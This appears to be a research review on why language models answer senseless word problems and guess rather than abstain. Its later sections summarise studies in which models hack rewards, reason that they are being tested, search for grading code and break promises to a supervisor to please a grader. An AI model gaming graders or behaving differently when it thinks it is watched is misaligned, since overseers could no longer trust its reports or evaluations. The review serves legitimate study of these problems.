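Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, review how mathematics educators explain children's unrealistic answers to word problems. Children may know that an answer is silly, but school problems have an answer, and the way to get it is to combine the numbers in the text, so pupils learn to skip picturing the situation. This works on standard problems but fails when the situation matters. For example, if Steve has four planks of 2.5 metres and needs planks of 1 metre, dividing the total of 10 metres by 1 gives ten planks, but he can cut only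 eight because each original plank leaves half a metre over.

If nearly every solved problem in a corpus ends in a number, a language model that has learned the pattern will put nearly all its probability on a number, whether or not the problem makes sense. Unanswered worksheets don't correct this, because they omit answers without indicating that a problem has none.

Strohmaier and colleagues checked whether the benchmarks have the same flaw. They found 213 studies of language models on word problems, of which 146 used GSM8K and 64 used SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems. They read 100 random problems from each benchmark. In GSM8K, two needed real-world knowledge and three had an odd but harmless setting, such as a census of unicorns. In SVAMP, 17 had an odd setting and nine made no sense because information was missing or the situation was impossible. With a sample of 100, the true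 share of senseless problems in SVAMP could be from about 4% to 16%.

Nine of the 100 SVAMP problems make no sense, but the answer key gives a number for each of them. A model that calculates an answer to every problem can therefore score 100%, while one that rightly declines those nine can score only 91%. The researchers instead accepted a response to a senseless problem only if it pointed out the fault or repaired it. Under this marking, a model that calculates perfectly but never questions a problem would score 91%. OpenAI's o3 scored 91.6% and GPT-5 scored 92.4%.

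In one quoted response, o3 calculated how much Lewis would save over a harvest season at $275 a week. The problem gives the season as 1,181 weeks, which is more than 22 years. The response multiplied the numbers correctly but included no comment on the season's length.

Models often declined to answer famous senseless problems like the one about the captain's age. Even GPT-3.5 did so in one of the published examples, possibly because the problem is so widely discussed. On 39 classic trick problems from the education literature, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 to 80% for GPT-5. Across all 27 senseless problems, classic or not, o3 calculated an answer without comment 29% of the time.

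Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models can't make sense of word problems because they predict tokens and never build a picture of the situation. That conclusion seems too strong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 both generate answers token by token, yet they differed by 29 points on the classic problems, so something besides the basic mechanism must matter. Every prompt also told the models that they were solving a mathematical word problem, which encouraged them to give an answer.

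### Missing premises

The classic problems are few and well known, so newer studies make large numbers of unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones. An older example of the kind of answer they look for comes from *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024). In one of its problems, Zoe has 42 bottles of water, drinks some and buys 30 more. Llama 2 assumed that she drank half and answered 51.

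Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define the damage precisely. A problem has premises *P* and a question *Q*, and *F*(*P*, *Q*) is the set of answers that follow logically from them. Removing the premise *P*ᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if

|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 and |*F*(*P* \ {*P*ᵢ}, *Q*)| ≠ 1

The 3-dollar price is such a premise in the previous section's problem, where Maya buys 4 notebooks and pays with a 20-dollar note. Without it, each notebook could cost any amount up to 5 dollars, and her change could be any amount below 20 dollars.

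The researchers removed a number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and replaced the question in each of 300 SVAMP problems with one from a different problem. They also generated 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*), and asked the models for their values. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of problems where the model pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

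| Model | Undefined formulas | SVAMP with swapped questions | GSM8K with a number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0 | 98.3 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 42.0 | 88.3 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 84.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 96.3 | 46.9 |
| o3-mini | 76.0 | 93.0 | 23.7 |
| o1 | 78.0 | 99.0 | 55.7 |

The two Qwen models are the most useful pair for separating causes because they started from the same pretraining. Their rates on the damaged GSM8K problems differ by almost 20 points, which must come from what the developers did after pretraining, not from web pages. The difference nearly disappears on the undefined formulas. In a more controlled test, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to undefined formulas. The model then declined fewer of the damaged GSM8K problems and wrote much longer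 answers.

DeepSeek-R1 usually noticed when a problem was missing a number, but it rarely stopped because of it. In 95.5% of its responses to the damaged GSM8K problems, it expressed doubt that the problem could be solved, on average by about the second step, yet it declined only 16.5% of them. Fan and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and does little to discourage length. That is plausible, but o1 is also a reasoning model, and it had the highest rates in the table.

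Several 2026 studies also suggest that abstention (declining to answer) depends heavily on what later training rewards. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model abstained on either 1% to 3% or at least 99% of GSM8K problems, depending on the penalty for wrong answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that larger models and better reasoners are not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions, but that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to handle them could match or beat much larger ones. The title of a third study states its main result: *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

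These comparisons hold the web text fixed and vary the later training. They don't include the base model, so they can't show how readily a model would make up a number straight after pretraining. The tendency could still start with homework text, but developers can evidently strengthen or remove it with little data.

### Unanswerable questions in 2026

The findings that models fail on problems with missing numbers are already partly out of date. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made several kinds of unanswerable question from 100 GSM8K problems and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini. All four recognised that essential information was missing 92% to 95% of the time, and recognised fabricated evidence 78% to 90% of the time.

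By contrast, three of the four models flagged impossible premises only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four on ordinary problems, flagged 47%. The pattern resembles the pupils' habit. A model can't do the calculation when a number is missing, so it has to detect the problem, but an absurd premise leaves every number in place.

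The test may have made this worse because its prompt required a final numerical answer in a fixed format, which encourages models that follow instructions closely to produce a number. GPT-4o mini also did the scoring, and Golsefid did not check its judgements against human ones.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a related test of eight newer models on multiple-choice science questions. It compares how often they abstained when the correct option was present and when it had been removed. A model that checks the options should abstain far more often in the second case. On average, the abstention rate rose by only 5 percentage points. The largest increases were 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, the only two that were statistically significant. The other six averaged about 3 points.

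The models differed much more in how often they abstained overall. With the right option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. Given the size of the increases, Terra and Sol must still have chosen an option at least 89% of the time when none was right. Astra was not very selective either, since it abstained on most questions that did have an answer. Differences this large between models from one company are probably due more to later training than to shared web text. But these are specialised science questions, and a model with little knowledge of the subject can't easily detect that the right option is missing, whereas a missing price in a word problem is much easier to detect.

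### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant facts

A model that has learned a method should still solve a problem when its names and numbers change. The 2024 benchmark GSM-Symbolic tested this by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 variants of each. All 25 models in the original study tended to do worse on the variants. GSM-Symbolic interprets this as a sign that the models were not really reasoning.

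Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all open and fairly old. A model that finds one of a problem's 50 variants hard will probably find the others hard too, so the variants aren't independent evidence. Once the researchers allowed for this, only eight models showed a statistically significant change.

They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured each problem's numerical load as

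*γ* = Σ log₁₀ *n*

where *n* runs over the whole numbers written as digits in the text. Maya's problem, with 4, 3 and 20, has a load of 2.4. Omar's, with 6, 5 and 50, has a load of 3.2. After the researchers took this into account, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Some of the models had just been worse at arithmetic with bigger numbers, which is a real weakness but not evidence of memorised wording.

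Changing the form of the answer helped distinguish the causes further. Phi-2 no longer had difficulty with the variants when it could write a short program to do the calculation. Gemma-2b improved when the solved examples in the prompt first listed the given quantities, so its errors probably came from mixing up what each number referred to. For only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. The eight models include both base models, such as Gemma-2-9b, and instruction-tuned ones, such as Gemma-7b-it, so the weakness isn't limited to one stage of training.

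Irrelevant facts are a separate test. In this version of Maya's problem, the colour of the notebooks makes no difference:

```
Maya buys 4 notebooks at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20 dollar note.
2 of the notebooks are blue. How much change does she get?
```

The answer is still 8 dollars, but a model that tends to use every number might include the 2 in its calculation. School problems encourage this habit because they often contain only the numbers that the solution needs. GSM-Symbolic reported that one added clause could reduce accuracy by up to 65%.

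The stronger models in Golsefid's study, which used the same 100 original problems, did much better. With irrelevant sentences added, o4-mini scored 97% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 95%, nearly the same as on the unaltered problems. These scores give more weight to the more heavily altered versions. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, fell from 89% to 68%. Phi-4-mini stayed at about 73%, so its weaker overall performance did not make it more sensitive to irrelevant sentences.

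*DERELAB* (2026), which tests whether models revise conclusions correctly when given new information, found a similar difference between older and newer models. On the easier problems, irrelevant updates led Llama-3.1-8B to change its answer wrongly in 36.2% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 15.2%. GPT-5.1's overall rate was 0.9%.

Irrelevant information in harder material can still mislead models that reason. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an irrelevant passage in a graduate economics exam lowered average accuracy by 11 to 14 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode, although they started from a higher score (67% compared with 44%). The groups contain different models, so the result doesn't show how reasoning training would affect any one model. But it makes it less likely that spelling out the steps, as a worked solution does, is enough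 to make a model ignore an irrelevant fact.

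## Whether exam text teaches models to please graders

There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to please graders than that exam text does. In one of OpenAI's models, this behaviour grew sharply during reinforcement learning, after pretraining. Training on documents can also change a model's behaviour, but the experiments showing this used text about AI systems, not worksheets or answer keys.

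### Imitation and reward

A model could learn to bluff on hard questions through imitation or through direct reward. A base model continues a text as its author might, so after an exam question it may write what a candidate would write, including a confident guess. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a grader scores highly, so a model could learn to please graders even if its pretraining corpus contained no exam pages.

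Models are more likely to learn bluffing from sample essays, students' own submissions and answers on homework forums, where users may compete for points, than from answer keys. Answer keys are usually written by teachers or examiners, who know the answers and have nobody to impress, so imitating them should, if anything, make a model more accurate. Essays published with their grades could teach the most about pleasing graders, because a model can learn which features go with a high mark.

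### Why guessing pays on most tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace bluffing partly to how tests are scored. Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above 0.

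A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose instructions that tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and that deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected score of an answer becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

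On a question with four options, a blind guess has a 0.25 chance of being right. Setting *t* to 0.25 makes the penalty for a wrong answer one third of a point, so the expected score of a blind guess is 0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0, the same as a blank. If the model can rule out one option, its chance rises to 1/3 and its expected score to 1/9, so guessing again scores better on average than leaving a blank.

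Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 such questions and have no idea about the other 40. Under the usual scoring, the model that guesses on those 40 averages 70 points and the one that abstains gets 60. With the penalty, both average 60.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and MuSR. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with errors. Some human exams penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. Practice material for those exams may well advise leaving some questions blank, so not all exam text encourages guessing.

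### What the account attributes to pretraining

The scoring argument explains why false answers persist through later training. Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why base models produce them, and it doesn't involve tests. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the corpus is correct. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict the text very badly.

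Exam pages could still make models less likely to admit ignorance. In Kalai and colleagues' formal model, the training text for a given question contains an answer with some probability *α* and an admission of ignorance otherwise. Answer keys almost never include "I don't know", so they should push *α* towards 1 for exam-style questions, and a base model that matched its corpus would rarely abstain on them. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students but don't draw this inference about exam pages. The inference doesn't assume that models want to please anyone.

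Always answering is also different from being overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, so answers it gave, say, a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. If exam text had taught the model to overstate its confidence, the base model should already have been poorly calibrated. However, the test allowed only the letters A to D, so it can't show whether the base model would have abstained if it could.

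A benchmark's scoring rule affects a model only if developers choose training methods by their benchmark scores or use a similar rule as the reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier methods that deduct a fixed penalty *λ* for each wrong answer during training. By the same algebra as before, answering then earns more reward on average than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1. *Honesty Is a Race* gives direct evidence that the reward matters, because the size of the penalty largely determined whether a small model abstained.

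*Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which emphasizes scoring. That emphasis fits the evidence on guessing, but it leaves open whether exam text makes models more likely to guess to begin with.

### Documents that change conduct

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic comes closest to testing whether training a model on text about gaming tests leads it to game them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one set in a fictional world where Claude often hacks its rewards and the other in a world where it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking in general terms without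 demonstrating it.

The researchers continued training several pretrained models on either 150 million tokens of the first set or 92 million of the second, repeating the data three times. They then gave the models office-style tasks with slightly leading instructions, such as writing a highly persuasive phone review. The table shows the percentage of responses with each behaviour for two of the models. XL is a large model from an internal series.

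| Model and behaviour | Before | After "Claude often hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The effects are clear but small in absolute terms, and model L showed no increase in reward hacking. In the "before" column, fewer than 1% of responses contained reasoning about reward, even though the models had finished pretraining, presumably on plenty of exam text. The prompts included only well-behaved examples and looked nothing like schoolwork, so this doesn't rule out a habit that appears only on exam-like pages.

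Most of the damage disappeared after realistic later training, either supervised training on example conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to overwrite the tests in Python tasks fell to about zero. Deceptive reasoning stayed slightly raised in only one version, at 1.5% compared with 0.1%. Small increases in reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance.

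In one follow-up, researchers first used supervised training to reduce models' reasoning about reward to very low levels, then used reinforcement learning in a toy environment that encouraged reward hacking. Every model hacked more, but those that were trained on the "Claude often hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more than the others. This suggests that text that seems to have no effect after one stage of training could still influence what a model learns in the next.

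Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of documents seen during pretraining itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining data. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic stories, articles and papers, which showed AI systems behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's. They trained another model on a corpus from which they had removed most text about AI.

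The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals. They had generated synthetic documents about situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the base models chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
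|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51 | 40 |
| Good AI conduct added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the effect of bad examples was small and limited to familiar ones. The difference persisted through supervised training and training on preferred answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. If exam text contains examples of bad habits, later training could reverse their effect in the same way.

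Even 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of base training produced most of the improvement. But Tice and colleagues ran each training condition only once and did not test reinforcement learning, the stage most likely to teach a model about graders. They also gave every model a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that it would know the test format. Because all the models had this heavy practice with exam-like text, comparing them can't show what effect it had.

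In a more recent experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The training was meant to stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to hack rewards, but it failed to do so.

### Describing conduct and exhibiting it

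The documents in these experiments describe behaviour, while answer keys only give examples of it. An article about Claude gaming its tests identifies an AI system, what it does and why, none of which appears in a key that reads "17. C". To learn to please graders from thousands of such keys, a model would have to infer a motive that is not in the text and apply it to itself.

Mark schemes and revision guides are a closer match. A guide might describe grader-pleasing by advising candidates to fill in every blank or use the examiner's preferred terms. But this advice is about students, whereas Hu and colleagues wrote their documents about Claude, the model they were training. Neither experiment tested whether advice to students would transfer to a model.

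The amount of text is probably sufficient. Even at this report's narrow estimate of 0.03%, a trillion-token corpus would contain 300 million tokens of it, more than either set Hu and colleagues used. However, those sets were concentrated at the end of training, and very little of the 300 million tokens would be about what examiners want.

### Growth during reinforcement learning

The best evidence that direct reward teaches models to please graders comes from studies of OpenAI's o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed the model through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model reasoned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about scoring and oversight, which they call metagaming, also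 rose on capability tests.

In one test, where the model had an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change. The model also began searching its environment for grading code. Although it reasoned about graders more, its rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

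An early checkpoint (saved version) from o3's reinforcement learning broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. Both checkpoints came from the same training run, so exam text in pretraining can't by itself explain why the gap grew, although it could have helped the model learn faster from its rewards.

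The same pattern appeared with morally neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or developers. Its choices between users and developers changed comparatively little, so it wasn't simply becoming more obedient to every authority in the documents.

Deliberately training other models to reward hack had a similar effect. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. But none of these comparisons starts from a base model. The early o3 checkpoint had already gone through some reinforcement learning, and the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had finished its ordinary post-training, so its 33-point gap could come from either pretraining or post-training.

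Later safety training had mixed results. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% on the log test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a fall could mean the model had stopped writing such reasoning down. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses they sampled.

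### The exam-taker persona

Reinforcement learning may link exam text to these results by bringing out a character the model already learned from the web. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, training a model to give a certain response to a prompt therefore also teaches it to be the kind of entity in its pretraining data that would respond that way.

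Neither source discusses exam-takers, but the argument easily extends to them. Much reinforcement learning uses self-contained problems with one correct answer, which the model must give in a fixed format. On the web, people who write answers like this are often doing schoolwork. Rewarding a model for such answers could therefore strengthen the whole character of an exam candidate, including a readiness to guess and a concern for marks.

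A LessWrong commenter made nearly this argument in response to *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' post about the o3 experiment. A prompt to find the correct answer to a maths problem resembles a graded school task, so it might activate a concept of a grader that the model formed in pretraining. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen that concept whenever using it raised the score. The commenter thought this version might be too specific, and proposed testing it by filtering the pretraining data and by suppressing the concept inside the model.

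The forum essay *Demand characteristics* makes the most developed case that pretraining and reward training jointly cause models to please graders. Its title is a psychology term for cues that let participants guess what an experiment is about and adjust their behaviour. According to the essay, models learn about reward models and alignment tests in pretraining but have no drive to score well. Some then reason about the rubric and earn more reward, so training reinforces that reasoning. This explains where the first examples of such reasoning come from, whereas a theory based only on reward has to assume they exist. But the models' knowledge of reward models and tests comes from writing about AI, so the argument would apply equally without any homework pages.

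Others think the exam-taker character matters less than the reward. *RL creates split personas* argues that a model given enough reinforcement learning adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward in the current context. This would explain why the same model can hack a test and be honest with a user. The model might learn the exam-taker from web text, along with many other characters, but reinforcement learning would determine when it adopts that one.

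The blogger Nostalgebraist doubts that the bad habits belong to a character. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes many of them as reflexes that were rewarded in training and persist where they no longer help. For example, models keep overselling their work even to a user who has made clear that this is unwelcome. An eager exam candidate, by contrast, would notice the examiner's irritation and change tactics. This is a good argument against the idea that models adopt a flexible exam-taker persona in everyday use, though it rests largely on personal experience. The o3 results suggest that models can be more flexible under test conditions, and Nostalgebraist accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they expect a grader to want.

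In the same discussion, a programmer compared OpenAI's Sol model to "a CS student following a rubric" because it skipped the research and revision requested in its prompt. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but a model could learn this behaviour from rewards alone.

A persona learned from solved exercises might not resemble a real student. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared what models said when playing chemistry students with 630 remarks by real learners. The models were too coherent, wordy and confident. This may be because they were trained on many more finished solutions than real attempts, but instruction training also favours fluent explanations.

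### Telling the causes apart

The clearest test would extend the experiment proposed earlier, in which prose replaces a corpus's study pages. Researchers would put the base models trained with and without those pages through identical reinforcement learning, and could measure the grader gap from the o3 study before and after. Measuring it on neutral choices, such as quotation marks, would keep differences in ability from affecting the results. The results would differ depending on whether one cause, the other, or both were responsible.

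| Cause | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of exam text | Larger gap with exam text | The difference may persist or shrink |
| Reward from graders | No difference | Both gaps grow equally |
| Exam text makes reward more effective | Little or no difference | The gap grows more with exam text |

Suppose the gap rose from 5 to 60 points in the model trained with exam text and from 5 to 40 in the model trained without it. Reinforcement learning alone would account for 35 points of the first model's increase, and the remaining 20 would come from its combination with exam text. Testing only the finished models would show the 20-point difference but not when it arose.

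A third model, trained without text about AI, would help separate the effect of school grading from the effect of the knowledge that *Demand characteristics* emphasises. Tice and colleagues have released such a model and its unfiltered counterpart. Researchers could apply reinforcement learning to both without paying for new pretraining.

An easier test could compare page layouts within one base model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models prompts that offer "I don't know" as an answer and state a penalty for mistakes. In one case the penalty was 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above about 99% confidence. Researchers could give a base model the same questions and penalties, once laid out as a practice exam and once as a message between colleagues. More guessing in the exam layout would support the explanation that the model is imitating exam text. If the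 base model guessed equally often in both layouts, and guessing rose in both after reinforcement learning, the reward would be the more likely cause.
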